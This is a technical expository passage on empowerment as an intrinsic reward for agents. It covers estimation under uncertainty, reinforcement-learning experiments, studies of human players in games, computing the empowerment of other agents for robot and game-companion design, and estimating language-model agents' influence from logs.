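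The calculation updates the belief as time passes, but not in response to anything the agent might see before the horizon ends. Like open-loop empowerment in the lift example, it therefore leaves out the control that comes from checking first and then deciding.

When an agent estimates its empowerment from its beliefs, ignorance lowers the estimate in the same way as randomness. Suppose the wiring of the two buttons never fails, but the agent doesn't know whether each button lights its own colour or the other one. If it is 90% sure that the wiring is straight, it makes the same predictions for the next press as it did for the faulty buttons, so its empowerment is again 0.53 bits. If it thinks both wirings are equally likely, its empowerment is zero, the same as for buttons that produce a random colour. But a single press would reveal the wiring and give the agent the full bit from then on,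 whereas pressing the random buttons would never give it control over the light.

An agent can separate the two cases by keeping several candidate models. It can average their predictions and compute one capacity, or compute a capacity for each model and average the results. The second number is never smaller than the first, because capacity is a convex function of the channel. For the unknown wiring, the first is zero and the second is 1 bit. For the random light, both are zero. The gap is the control that the agent lacks only because it doesn't know which model is right. This works if the candidate models are sound, but if each one is learned from a handful of samples, the average capacity is biased upward, as estimates from counts are.

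Jung and colleagues dealt with ignorance more simply, by raising the score of uncertain predictions:

adjusted score = estimate + u × (log N − estimate)

Here N is the number of action sequences, and u runs from 0 for the most certain predictions to 1 for the least certain. With 125 sequences, the most uncertain state gets the highest possible score, 6.97 bits. The bonus is designed to create the same upward error that misleads an agent with too few samples, but it fades as data accumulate.

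They tested this on a pendulum that a weak motor has to swing upright. With empowerment and a Gaussian-process model, the agent settled into its final behaviour after 3 episodes of 500 steps. RMAX, a standard method that also favours unexplored states, needed 23 episodes with its coarsest grid and 165 with its finest. RMAX ended up performing somewhat better on the task, which it was explicitly optimising. Empowerment does not account for all of the difference in speed, because the Gaussian processes could generalise from nearby states, while RMAX had to visit every cell of its grid and discover where the reward was.

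Other researchers give the agent a separate drive to improve its model. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) points out that rewards for novelty or surprise never run out in a noisy region. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) instead uses *information gain*, which rewards actions whose results should improve the model. In its experiments, information gain led to more thorough exploration than novelty did, both with tables of counts and with a neural world model.

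*From Curiosity to Competence* combines information gain with empowerment as either a sum or a product. If the model predicts no control in an unfamiliar place because it has too little data, the product gives the agent no reward for exploring there, while the sum still does. In 2021, Becker-Ehmck and colleagues proposed a single reward for the same purpose, called *empowerment gain*. The agent receives it for experience that improves its estimate of its own empowerment.

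### Building the model around influence

A model can also underestimate empowerment by leaving out something the agent controls. On the grid with the pushable box, a model that omitted the box would miss up to 1.86 bits of empowerment. This is a risk with images, because a model with limited capacity may store the moving background and lose a small object in front of it.

Bharadhwaj, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2022), in *INFOrmation Prioritization through EmPOWERment in Visual Model-Based RL*, give priority to what the agent can influence. Their model compresses each image into a latent state Z, and training includes the term

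I(Aₜ₋₁; Zₜ | Zₜ₋₁)

The empowerment term is large if a decoder can tell from two successive latent states which action the agent took between them. Other terms keep the latent state predictable and useful for predicting the reward. The model stores other details of the image only after it has met these requirements.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots with unrelated videos playing in the background. Some scenes also contained other robots that looked controllable but did not respond to the agent. The method earned up to 20% more reward than competing methods after a million steps of experience. This shows that the latent state is useful for control, but not that its mutual information is an accurate estimate of empowerment. In the published algorithm, the network that produces the latent state also receives the previous action as an input, so the latent state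 could contain a copy of that action. The mutual information would then be high even if nothing in the image had changed, just as it would be for an agent whose sensor records its own past actions.

Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2024), in *Latent-Predictive Empowerment*, address the cost of finding the best set of skills. To compare sets of skills, an agent must know where each skill in each set would lead, and the search may involve thousands of sets that differ only slightly. Running them all in the world would take far too long, so earlier methods relied on a full simulator. Levy and colleagues use a simpler model that turns a sequence of actions into a latent code for the final state. They score a set of skills by

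J = I(Z; Zₙ) − E[D(p(zₙ|a) ‖ p(zₙ|sₙ))]

In this formula, Z is the skill and Zₙ is the code the model predicts from the actions a. The second distribution in the divergence is the code another network produces from the real final state sₙ.

In the two-step grid example, 25 sequences lead from the middle of the grid to 13 cells. If the model gives every sequence its own code and the agent uses all of them equally often, the first term is log₂ 25 = 4.64 bits, as if each sequence had a different result. But five sequences end in the starting cell, so that cell doesn't determine which of the five codes was used. The network that receives only the final cell has to spread its probability over all five, which subtracts log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits for each of those sequences. Averaged over all 25 sequences, the penalty is 1.10 bits. The score is therefore 4.64 − 1.10 = 3.54 bits, which is the correct mutual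 information for equally likely sequences.

For fixed action sequences, the penalty is at least as large as the overcount, so the score cannot exceed the true mutual information between skills and final states. This holds only if the final states in the penalty are real, but most of them can come from stored experience, so the agent does not have to rerun every candidate skill. Levy and colleagues' method found sets of skills about as large as those found by the leading simulator-based method, including in settings with images and much randomness. Other methods that learned a model did worse.

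A 2025 method called Empowerment through Causal Learning builds the model around a graph of which actions and objects affect which others. The agent explores to increase its empowerment, as calculated from the graph, and uses the new data to correct the graph. The graph can reduce the bias from small samples. Suppose the 25 outcomes in the counting example consist of five positions for the robot and five settings of a lamp that it can't affect. If the graph has no link from the robot's actions to the lamp, only the five positions matter, and the excess after 100 samples falls from about 0.7 bits to 0.12. But if the robot can change the lamp, the estimate leaves out that influence, however many samples the agent collects, until the agent revises the graph.

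## What agents do when empowerment is their reward

The simplest way for an agent to act on its empowerment estimates is to move greedily, always choosing the next state with the highest empowerment. Alternatively, it can treat empowerment as a reward and use reinforcement learning to maximise the discounted sum over time. If the agent also has a task, the designer can add empowerment to the task reward as a bonus, r + βE(s), where β sets the weight.

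These rules can produce different behaviour. Suppose an agent is in a room where its empowerment is 2 bits. A passage two cells long, with 1 bit in each cell, leads to a hall with 3 bits. A greedy agent never enters the passage. An agent that maximises the discounted sum of empowerment crosses if the discount factor is 0.9, because staying is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 and crossing is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 30 = 26.2. With a discount factor of 0.5 it stays, because staying is worth 4 and crossing only 3. The designer therefore has to set both the horizon inside the empowerment calculation and the discount factor applied to future empowerment.

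### Balancing a pendulum

Jung and colleagues tested the greedy rule on a pole hinged to a motor. The pole starts out hanging down. The motor is too weak to lift it in one go, so it has to rock the pole back and forth to build up speed. In this test the agent had the true equations of motion instead of a learned model. It repeated four steps:

1. Read the pole's angle and speed.
2. Work out the next state for each of five motor settings.
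3. From each of those states, follow all 125 sequences of three further actions, add a little noise to the results, and estimate empowerment with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm.
4. Apply the motor setting that leads to the highest estimate.

The agent swung the pole up and balanced it for the rest of the 20-second run. Jung and colleagues also computed the best behaviour for an agent whose explicit goal was to get the pole upright as fast as possible and keep it there. The two agents moved the pole in nearly the same way.

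A pole balanced upright has high empowerment because gravity amplifies small pushes. If the pole tips slightly, gravity pulls it further over, whereas a hanging pole gets pulled back to where it was. For a pole one metre long without friction, a small steady push lasting one second moves a balanced pole about 5.2 times as far as a hanging one. The noise is the same in both positions, so the results of different pushes are easier to tell apart near upright. In the formula for a linear channel, making one direction 5.2 times as responsive adds at most log₂ 5.2 = 2.4 bits.

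This amplification weakens as the pole tips and disappears when the pole is horizontal. Empowerment therefore falls as the pole tips to either side of upright, so a greedy agent corrects each small tilt. It is harder to explain why the agent raises the pole from the bottom, since it looks only a short way ahead. Jung and colleagues attribute this to the smoothness of the system, which means that local differences in empowerment can guide the agent towards the distant peak. They say it is an open question which systems have this property.

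The same rule kept a simulated bicycle upright for 20 seconds from many starting positions, with leans of up to 10 degrees. Once the bicycle leans more than 12 degrees, it has fallen and no action has any effect, so its empowerment is zero. In many of the failed runs, no rider could have prevented the fall. The rule also made a two-jointed gymnast swing up into a handstand and hold it. Jung and colleagues had taken one of the gymnast's three actions from a controller designed for balancing in a handstand, so the agent did not have to discover how to balance. Empowerment led it to the position where this action was useful.

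The designers' knowledge of the desired behaviour also influenced the settings. Jung and colleagues chose the shortest horizon that produced the desired effect in each task, and found suitable noise levels by trial and error. The experiments show that empowerment can replace a hand-written reward in these tasks, but someone who didn't know the desired behaviour might not have chosen settings that produce it.

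Empowerment also suits all three tasks because success in each means avoiding states where the agent loses control. Jung and colleagues point out that empowerment would not help if the goal were to hold the pole at some arbitrary slant. They compare an agent whose goal is unknown to a goalkeeper who waits in the middle before a penalty kick.

### Why an agent stays put

In most tasks, unlike the pendulum's, the goal is not to stay where influence is highest, so an empowerment bonus can keep the agent from finishing. Suppose a robot in a maze receives a reward of 1 for reaching an exit, which ends the episode. At a junction its empowerment is 3 bits, and the bonus has a weight of 0.1. With a discount of 0.9, waiting at the junction forever is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3, while the exit is worth at most 1 plus the small bonuses collected on the way. The robot therefore waits at the junction, even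 though it has learned the task perfectly well.

Lowering the weight removes the problem in this example, but it also weakens the bonus everywhere else. Garg and colleagues found that the estimated empowerment of a four-legged robot playing football drops sharply when it kicks the ball away. A bonus for every step would therefore discourage the robot from kicking the ball to score.

One known remedy is to reward changes in empowerment with a bonus of γE(s′) − E(s), where γ is the discount and s′ the next state. When the discounted bonuses are summed over a long path, each later state's empowerment is added once and subtracted once, leaving only −E(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent can't change where it started, so the bonus doesn't alter which policy is best. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved this for all bonuses of this form in 1999. The bonus can still guide an agent early in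 training, before it has learned the task's rewards.

Kobayashi uses empowerment to choose among actions instead of adding it to the reward. The agent learns a policy from the task reward, and this policy proposes several actions at each step. A second procedure then picks one, favouring actions with more influence. The designer can change the strength of this preference at any time, whereas a change to the weight of an empowerment bonus in the reward takes effect only after the agent relearns the value of each state. Kobayashi reports that the method improved performance on simulated walking and running tasks.

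### Crediting the best state on the path

Garg and colleagues wanted a robot to visit places with high empowerment, explore from there and then leave without a penalty. They therefore give each step of an episode the same credit, the highest empowerment that the robot reached at any point in that episode. Three short paths through a maze show the difference from an ordinary sum:

| Path | Empowerment at each step (bits) | Sum | Highest value |
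|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the junction and waits | 1, 3, 3, 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Passes the junction and explores a corridor | 1, 3, 1, 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Never reaches the junction | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1 |

Rewarding the sum of empowerment over time favours waiting at the junction. Rewarding the highest empowerment reached favours going to the junction, but the reward is the same whether the agent then waits or moves on, so the task can determine which it does.

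During an episode the robot doesn't yet know what its highest value will be, so a network B learns to predict it from the current state s and action a. Training minimises the average of

(B(s, a) − max Ê(sₖ))²

where Ê is the estimate learned from recordings and the maximum runs over all states sₖ in the episode, past and future. The robot then chooses actions that maximise f(s, a, g) + βB(s, a), plus a term that rewards some randomness. The function f scores how likely the action is to lead to the goal g. The weight β shrinks to zero by halfway through training, so later behaviour depends on the task alone.

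Garg and colleagues tested the bonus on four simulated tasks that give no reward until the robot reaches its goal. They paired each task with different recordings, which they used both to estimate empowerment and to provide extra training data. Each comparison used five training runs.

| Task | Recordings | Effect of adding the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm moves a cube to one of 30 positions | Purposeful movements | Better |
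| Robot arm moves a cube to one of 30 positions | Very noisy movements | Better |
| Four-legged robot reaches one of 25 cells in a maze | Long, purposeful walks | Better |
| Four-legged robot reaches one of 25 cells in a maze | Short fragments | Better |
| Four-legged robot reaches one of 25 cells in a maze | Near-random wandering | No difference |
| Point reaches one of 41 cells in a maze with random teleporters | Short fragments | Better |
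| Point reaches one of 41 cells in a maze with random teleporters | Long, purposeful paths | No difference |
| Four-legged robot pushes a ball to one of 8 goals | Long, purposeful play | No difference |
| Four-legged robot pushes a ball to one of 8 goals | Short fragments | No difference |

The bonus helped in five of the nine pairings and did no harm in the other four. The comparison somewhat favours the bonus, because Garg and colleagues tried three weights for each pairing and reported the best, while the agent without a bonus had no weight to tune. For the cube, a weight of 10 worked best and a weight of 3 helped only slightly. In the maze with the four-legged robot and purposeful recordings, all three weights helped.

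One possible reason for the lack of improvement at football is that empowerment peaks at the ball, and the robot starts only a short distance behind it. Once most episodes include a visit to the ball, they all receive about the same bonus, so the bonus doesn't help the robot learn which way to push.

Garg and colleagues also added the empowerment bonus to methods that already explore. Random network distillation rewards states that a network predicts badly, which tend to be unfamiliar. Adding empowerment improved its results for the cube and in both mazes. Adding empowerment to SUPE, a method that reuses skills extracted from recordings, sped up learning for the cube and the four-legged robot's maze. These results are more informative than the comparison with an agent that has no exploration bonus, because they suggest that empowerment identifies useful places that novelty alone does not.

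### Empowerment before the task

Another way to stop empowerment from competing with a task is to train agents on it first and then remove it. In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, Schneider and colleagues trained agents in a grid world with empowerment as the only reward. They then replaced it with a reward for reaching a particular cell and measured how quickly the agents adapted. With the simpler learning algorithms, they repeated this for every possible goal, which took 835 training runs per algorithm.

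The benefit of pre-training depended on the algorithm. It was clear for REINFORCE, a basic method that makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them, and smaller for an actor-critic method, which also learns to predict future reward. PPO, a more advanced actor-critic method, showed no clear benefit. DQN, which learns a value for each action, learned faster with pre-training and ended up slightly better. Schneider and colleagues suggest that pre-training makes learning less erratic, which matters less for algorithms that already have ways to steady it.

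The benefit was also smaller when the horizon was very short or very long. The discounted sum of capacities at several horizons worked well without tuning the horizon. Schneider and colleagues also tried starting from the policy that Blahut-Arimoto produces while computing empowerment. This worked better than starting from scratch, but not as well as starting from a policy that seeks out highly empowered states.

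These experiments compare pre-training on empowerment only with no pre-training, so they can't show that empowerment prepares an agent better than curiosity or another general reward would. The benefit may also arise simply because an agent that has learned to head for the well-connected middle of a grid is, on average, closer to a randomly chosen goal. Schneider and colleagues expect larger benefits in more complex environments but leave those environments for later work, since they computed empowerment exactly from the known rules of the grid.

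### Curiosity and entropy

Curious agents can get stuck on randomness they can't control, such as a screen full of static. *From Curiosity to Competence* and other papers call this the "noisy TV" problem, which agents that seek empowerment don't have.

Entropy maximisation comes in two common forms. *State entropy* measures how evenly an agent spreads its time over different states. On a noise-free grid, an agent that maximises it visits every cell equally often, including corners and dead ends. A greedy empowerment-seeking agent walks to the middle, where it has the most options, and stays there, so its behaviour hardly varies. *Action entropy* measures how evenly the agent chooses among its actions, regardless of their effects, so it can be high even where empowerment is zero.

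Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, compared influence and curiosity directly. They added one of two bonuses to a standard actor-critic agent in small grid worlds that reward only the final goal. The curiosity bonus was high when a network had trouble compressing and reconstructing the current view. The influence bonus was high when knowing the agent's action made the next view easier to predict. It had no maximum over actions, so it is closer to effective empowerment. The table gives the average number of steps before an agent solved each task reliably, over ten training runs:

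| Task | No bonus | Curiosity bonus | Influence bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a goal in the third of three rooms | 6,700,000 | 330,000 | 670,000 |
| Fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal | 2,800,000 | 1,200,000 | 2,700,000 |
| Fetch a key from one end of a corridor to reach a ball at the other | 250,000 | 280,000 | 210,000 |

The influence and curiosity bonuses both helped greatly in the first task, with the three rooms, and curiosity helped more. In the second task the differences were not statistically significant, although curiosity did better once Massari and colleagues removed one unusual run. In the third task, agents with the influence bonus were fastest. Runs that never succeeded were counted as taking ten million steps, which strongly affects some of the averages. The results show that a reward for influence can help an agent explore, but neither bonus was better across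 all three tasks.

### Players of an alchemy game

Psychologists have used empowerment to explain what people do when nobody gives them a goal. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) studied 29,493 players of the online game Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine two elements at a time to create new ones, up to 720 in total. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work, but they make intuitive sense (fire and earth produce lava, for example). The players made about 4.7 million attempts, averaging 158 attempts and 51 elements each.

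Brändle and colleagues defined an element's empowerment as the number of different elements it can produce when combined with every element in the game. "Human" leads to 83 others, while "alien" leads to one. In a game without randomness, this is close to ordinary one-step empowerment, apart from the logarithm. But it scores each element separately and assumes that the player already has every possible partner. A new element adds less to a player's actual options if the inventory can already produce the same things.

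Players don't know the recipes in advance, so Brändle and colleagues approximated their expectations with two neural networks that worked from the meanings of words. One predicted whether a combination would succeed, and the other predicted what it would produce. A combination's value was the chance of success multiplied by the average empowerment of the predicted results. They tested how well this value distinguished the combination a player chose from a random one the player could have tried instead. They trained the networks on parts of the real recipe list, so the predictions may have reflected more knowledge of the recipes than some players had.

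The regression coefficient for empowerment was 0.38, where zero would mean no relationship. The coefficient for uncertainty, which favours elements that the player has rarely used, was 0.22. Players were also more likely to use a new element immediately if it was empowering, and to keep playing after finding an empowering element. They were less likely to keep playing after recent successes that were not empowering, perhaps because players like to stop just after finding something.

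With millions of choices, even a tiny effect is statistically significant, so the size of the effect matters more than its significance. The main rival explanation is that players simply choose combinations they expect to work, since a failed combination can't empower anyone. Brändle and colleagues tested this in two ways:

| Analysis | Coefficient for empowerment |
|---|---|
| Together with uncertainty | 0.38 |
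| With a preference for recently used elements added | 0.40 |
| Controlling for the predicted chance of success | 0.12 |
| Comparing successes only with successes, and failures with failures | 0.08 |

The analyses calculate empowerment in somewhat different ways, so the coefficients aren't strictly comparable. Still, much of the apparent effect of empowerment seems to come from expecting success, and a smaller part from empowerment itself. The preference for recently used elements had a much larger coefficient, 1.76, partly because the game leaves them on the screen after a failed attempt.

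In a follow-up experiment, 97 people played a simplified version of the game. Another 98 played a version with the same recipes but scrambled pictures and meaningless names. Empowerment had a coefficient of 0.30 in the first group and −0.05 in the second. Players therefore seem to use what they know about the world to guess which elements will be useful. The result also makes it unlikely that the structure of the recipe list alone produced the effect.

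The game study doesn't establish that people value influence for its own sake. The game visibly measures progress by the number of elements found, and an element that leads to many others helps players increase that number. In the follow-up, participants also received money for new elements. A player who planned ahead to collect as many as possible would behave much like one who enjoyed having options. Brändle and colleagues also mention that players may set themselves particular goals, such as making a solar cell, or want to learn how the game works.

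### Exploring an open world

In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) used Crafter, a simple two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Players gather food and materials, make tools and fight monsters. The researchers analysed how 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults played for up to 20 minutes with no stated goal or visible score. They measured progress by how many of the game's milestones each player reached, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe.

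For adults, this progress was positively correlated with empowerment, the entropy of the states they visited, and information gain, which measures how often they tried unfamiliar actions. For children, it was correlated with empowerment and entropy but not with information gain. These correlations were significant at the 5% level, which requires a correlation of roughly 0.4 or more in groups this small. The preprint, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025), had reported no significant link with information gain for people in general, so the information gain result is less settled than the other two.

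Lidayan and colleagues calculated empowerment from each player's own history. They counted what had followed each action in every state, used the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm to compute one-step empowerment, and added the results over all states. They left out movement and described a state by what the player was facing and carrying, and any recent gain in health, food, water or energy. The total therefore measures how much control a player has experienced across the whole game, rather than the player's options at one moment.

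A total of this kind grows as players reach more states. The treatment of untried actions may strengthen the effect, because the calculation assumes that they lead to every state with equal probability. Taken literally, this assumption gives a state almost 1 bit as soon as the player has tried a single action there once. With 100 possible states, for example, the capacity is 0.96 bits, because the known result of the tried action is easy to distinguish from the result of an untried one, which could be any of the 100. The milestones are also changes that players bring about through their actions, so a player who reaches more of them will tend to score higher on empowerment for that reason alone. The correlation could therefore appear even if no player was seeking influence.

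Lidayan and colleagues trained some artificial agents to seek novelty and others to seek varied states. They trained none to seek empowerment because calculating it would have taken too much computation. The novelty-seeking agents still reached higher empowerment than the children, which shows that high empowerment can be a by-product of seeking something else. Adults scored higher than all the trained agents on all three measures, but they already knew about trees, tools and food, while the agents started with no knowledge.

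Goals may also explain part of the children's behaviour. Among ten children who talked to themselves while playing, those who voiced goals more often, such as needing to mine something, reached more milestones per life in the game (r = 0.80). Lidayan and colleagues treat this as preliminary because the group was tiny and the children who were exploring well may have had more goals to talk about.

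## Computing empowerment for another agent

An agent can learn about its own actions and sensors by using them. An observer that computes empowerment for somebody else can't do this, and has to supply four things:

- the actions open to the other agent, whether or not it ever takes them
- what the other agent can perceive, and how finely
- the shared dynamics, meaning the probability of each next state given what everyone does
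- the policies of everyone else who affects the outcome, including the observer

The observer is part of the other agent's surroundings, so the observer's own policy is on the list and it has to predict its own actions. It doesn't have to predict the other agent's actions, because the maximum over action probabilities takes the place of that agent's policy.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues write this out for a person h and a robot r who act at the same time. They average the robot's policy π_r into the person's channel:

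p(s′ | s, a_h) = Σ π_r(a_r | s) P(s′ | s, a_h, a_r)

The sum runs over the robot's actions a_r, and P is the probability of the next state s′ given both actions. The person's one-step empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

E_h(s | π_r) = max I(A_h; S′ | s)

For longer horizons, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues repeat the averaging at every step and use directed information, so that the person can react along the way. With more agents, the sum would run over every combination of their actions, each weighted by its probability. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also assume that the person and the robot both see the full state. An observer of a real person would have to replace S′ with what the person perceives of it.

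### A door that a robot controls

A person in a room can stay or try to leave. A robot decides at the same moment whether to open the door, and the person then perceives whether they are in the room or in the corridor. The person's empowerment depends on how often the robot opens the door:

| Robot's policy | Person's empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|
| Always opens | 1 |
| Opens nine times in ten, at random | 0.76 |
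| Opens half the time, at random | 0.32 |
| Never opens | 0 |

In the third row, the maximum occurs when the person tries to leave 40% of the time. Half of these attempts succeed, so the person ends up in the corridor 20% of the time, which gives 0.72 bits of diversity. The outcome of each attempt has 1 bit of uncertainty, so the unpredictability averages 0.4 bits, and the difference is 0.32 bits.

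The person, the room and the door are the same in every row, so the estimate is partly a forecast of the robot's own behaviour, and an error in that forecast is enough to make the estimate wrong. If the robot will always open the door, but its program treats its future actions as random, it computes 0.32 bits instead of 1. If it computes 1 bit because it plans to open the door and then changes its plan, the person has less influence than the robot calculated. To raise the person's empowerment, the robot has to repeat the calculation for each policy it is considering, which in this case leads it to open the door every time.

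Mistakes about the other three items distort the result just as easily. Suppose the robot always opens the door. An observer that wrongly believes the door sticks half the time computes 0.32 bits. One that wrongly thinks the person could also crawl out through a vent computes log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. One that wrongly thinks the person can't tell the room from the corridor computes zero bits.

The person's empowerment also depends on whether they learn what the robot will do before they act. Suppose the robot tosses its coin in advance and the person can see whether the door is open before choosing. Their empowerment is then 1 bit when the door is open and 0 when it is closed, for an average of 0.5 bits. This is more than the 0.32 bits they have when they must choose without knowing, even though the robot's policy and the person's available actions are the same in both cases.

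### Options that exist and options someone knows of

Suppose now that the robot always opens the door when the person tries to leave, but the person believes it is locked. The person's empowerment is 1 bit under the true dynamics but zero under their beliefs. In *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) write p for probabilities in the physical world and q for those in the agent's internal model. They also note that researchers often simplify the computation by assuming the agent knows parts of the true dynamics.

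An observer adds a third model, its own. Suppose the room also has a window that leads to a garden. The person knows about the window but thinks the door is locked, while the robot knows about the door but thinks the window is painted shut.

| Whose model | Outcomes the person could choose | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The true dynamics | Room, corridor, garden | 1.58 |
| The person's | Room, garden | 1 |
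| The robot's | Room, corridor | 1 |

The person and the robot calculate the same empowerment for the person, although they disagree about every way out. Comparing the two values would not reveal the disagreement, because empowerment measures how many outcomes the person can choose between, not which ones.

The choice of model also affects what a helpful robot would do. If the robot uses its own model, telling the person that the door opens doesn't raise their calculated empowerment, since the calculation already includes the corridor. The robot might also park in front of the window, which it believes is useless. If it instead uses its best guess at the person's beliefs, it has a reason to tell them that the door opens. But it would have the same reason to tell them this if the door were locked, because a false belief in an exit raises empowerment calculated this way as much as a true one.

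People often have partial knowledge. Suppose the door has two buttons, only one of which opens it, and the person has time to press one. An observer who can see the wiring credits the person with 1 bit. If the person has no idea which button works, either one opens the door half the time, and their empowerment is 0.32 bits. If a worn label points to the right button 80% of the time, it is 0.62 bits. Salge and colleagues give the general rule in their 2013 review:

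E_free ≤ E(K) ≤ E(R)

E_free is the empowerment of an agent that knows nothing about its current state. E(K) is the average empowerment of an agent that can recognise some *context* K, such as what the label says, and E(R) is the average for one that knows the full state R. An observer that sees more than the person could avoid overestimating the person's empowerment by computing E(K) with the contexts the person can recognise, but it would first have to find out what those are.

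### A companion in a dungeon game

The early attempts to compute empowerment for someone else avoided most of these problems by using games and simulations, in which the programmer defines every action and sensor. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, designed a computer-controlled companion for the player of a simple dungeon game. The player, the companion and their enemies take turns to move one step, shoot or do nothing. The companion has no script for helping. On each turn it picks the action with the highest value of

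0.5 · E[E_player] + 0.2 · E[E_companion] + 0.3 · E[E_transfer]

The outer E in each term is an average over what might happen before the player's or companion's next turn. The first two terms are the player's and the companion's own empowerment, calculated two moves ahead. The third is *transfer empowerment*, the capacity of the channel from one agent's actions to another agent's observations. Here the channel runs from the companion's actions to what the player perceives, so the term is high where the companion could make a difference to the player. Guckelsberger and his co-authors call the method *coupled empowerment maximisation*, and they found the weights by experiment.

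Each term visibly affects the companion's behaviour. A companion that maximised only its own empowerment would stay in the middle of a room and avoid narrow corridors, where it has fewer places to go. With a weight of at least 0.3 on transfer empowerment, it follows the player through the corridor. It also avoids blocking the player, because that would reduce the player's empowerment. When an enemy is about to kill the player, the companion shoots the enemy, even if the companion is in no danger.

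Two of the results required changes to the calculation. In many games, a wounded character can do everything a healthy one can until its health reaches zero, so an injury doesn't lower empowerment unless the calculation looks far enough ahead to include the character's death. The companion therefore ignored attacks that would only wound the player. Guckelsberger and colleagues added noise to the transition probabilities so that a character's actions fail more often as its health falls. Empowerment then declined with each wound, so the companion responded sooner.

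The other change concerned the player's policy. A companion can compute the player's empowerment in a given state without predicting the player's behaviour, but it must predict that behaviour to work out which states are likely to come next and how safe it will be in them. Guckelsberger and colleagues first assumed that all the player's actions were equally likely. Since one of those actions was to shoot the companion, the companion tended to keep out of the player's line of fire. They fixed this with a rule called *trust*, which removes from the calculation any action by the player that would probably reduce the companion's empowerment to zero. They assumed this rule rather than having the companion learn it by watching a player, and they suggest learning the real distribution of a player's actions in future work.

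In the last scene, enemies threaten the player and the companion at the same time. The companion first saves itself while the player takes a hit, then kills the enemy attacking the player. If the player is one hit from death and the weight on the player's empowerment is above 0.5, the companion sacrifices itself instead.

These demonstrations used a few hand-built scenes, and the researchers judged them by watching what the companion did. They left the question of whether people would enjoy playing with such a companion for later work. An observer that can compute another agent's options well enough to protect them can also compute how to remove them. *New And Surprising Ways To Be Mean* (2018) describes opponents that choose actions to raise their own empowerment and lower the player's.

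### A proposed replacement for the three laws of robotics

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, applied similar terms to robots that work near people. In Isaac Asimov's stories, a robot must not harm a human or allow one to come to harm, must obey orders, and must protect its own existence, in that order of priority. Salge and Polani argue that no one can program these laws directly, since even lawyers disagree about what counts as harm. They propose three quantities for a robot to maximise instead:

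| Quantity | Channel | Law it roughly corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | Human's actions to human's sensors | Do no harm, and prevent harm |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | Human's actions to robot's sensors | Obey orders |
| Robot empowerment | Robot's actions to robot's sensors | Protect yourself |

They present these as heuristics that capture part of the intention behind the laws, and not as a complete account of ethical behaviour.

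Their simulation of human empowerment has a laser beam that blocks a person's way but doesn't harm the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because this lets the person walk past. The effect is strong only when the person is close enough to get past the beam within the horizon, so the robot has no reason to block it earlier. The person's empowerment is low when the robot stands right next to them, because it gets in their way. When the robot is far away, its exact position doesn't affect the person's empowerment.

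Transfer empowerment is meant to keep the robot at the person's service, since a robot that maximises only the other two quantities may drift away. In one simulation, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it can see them. Transfer empowerment is then high wherever there is a clear line of sight, because the person's movements determine the robot's. Salge and Polani suggest that people could learn to use these reliable responses as a simple gesture language. The pairing of gestures and responses can be arbitrary, as long as it is consistent. A robot that always moved left when the person pointed right would score as high as one that moved right, so the person would have to learn the pairing before they could direct the robot.

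Salge and Polani prefer this direction to the one in the dungeon game, from companion to player. A robot can make its own responses more reliable, but it should not require the person to become more predictable. They also describe control over something two agents share as a limited resource, so if one agent has full control, the other has none. The door example shows that this depends on the assumptions in each calculation. If the robot always opens the door, the person has 1 bit of control over which side they end up on. If the person always tries to leave, the robot also has 1 bit of control over that, since it can let them out or keep them in. Each calculation holds the other agent's policy fixed, so both agents can have the full bit.

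Human empowerment and transfer empowerment differ because of the choice of sensors. If the person and the robot could both perceive everything, the two quantities would be identical. Salge and Polani kept them distinct by having the simulated person and the robot each sense only their own position. They add that the choice of human sensors largely determines which of a person's abilities the robot would protect. A robot that models people as sensing only their location would keep their path clear, but would not count a broken phone as a loss to them.

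To compute human empowerment, the robot needs to predict the results of actions, recognise which objects are people, and model what those people can do and perceive. Salge and Polani acknowledge that this is not trivial, but argue that the method would apply to many situations once the robot has these parts. In their simulations, they supplied the parts themselves.

Another of their simulations shows how the robot's computed empowerment depends on the prediction of human behaviour. The robot switches off for safety when a person comes too close, which reduces its empowerment to zero. Salge and Polani simulated 2,000 random paths that the person might take over the next three steps and computed the robot's empowerment at each position. They then repeated the calculation with a more accurate model, in which the person was heading for the upper left. The dangerous region moved and the contrast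 between good and bad positions became sharper, although the room and the two agents' abilities had not changed.

The robot would also need a rule for combining the three quantities. If it ranked them strictly, with human empowerment first, it would in practice ignore the other two, since it can nearly always find some slight improvement in human empowerment. A weighted sum requires choosing weights, as in the dungeon game. Salge and Polani conjecture that human empowerment alone would be enough if the robot looked far enough ahead, because a robot that is broken or out of reach can't help anyone later. They did not test this. With the short horizons that are practical, a robot might catch someone about to fall into a pit, but it could not recognise a restriction that benefits the person years later.

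### Estimating the influence of language-model agents from text

A language model agent, such as one that browses websites, reads and writes text, so an observer has no ready list of states to count. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, which Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner presented at the ICML conference in 2026, describes how to estimate effective empowerment from logs of what such agents read and did. This version of effective empowerment uses the agent's next action in place of a skill and averages over the states the agent visits.

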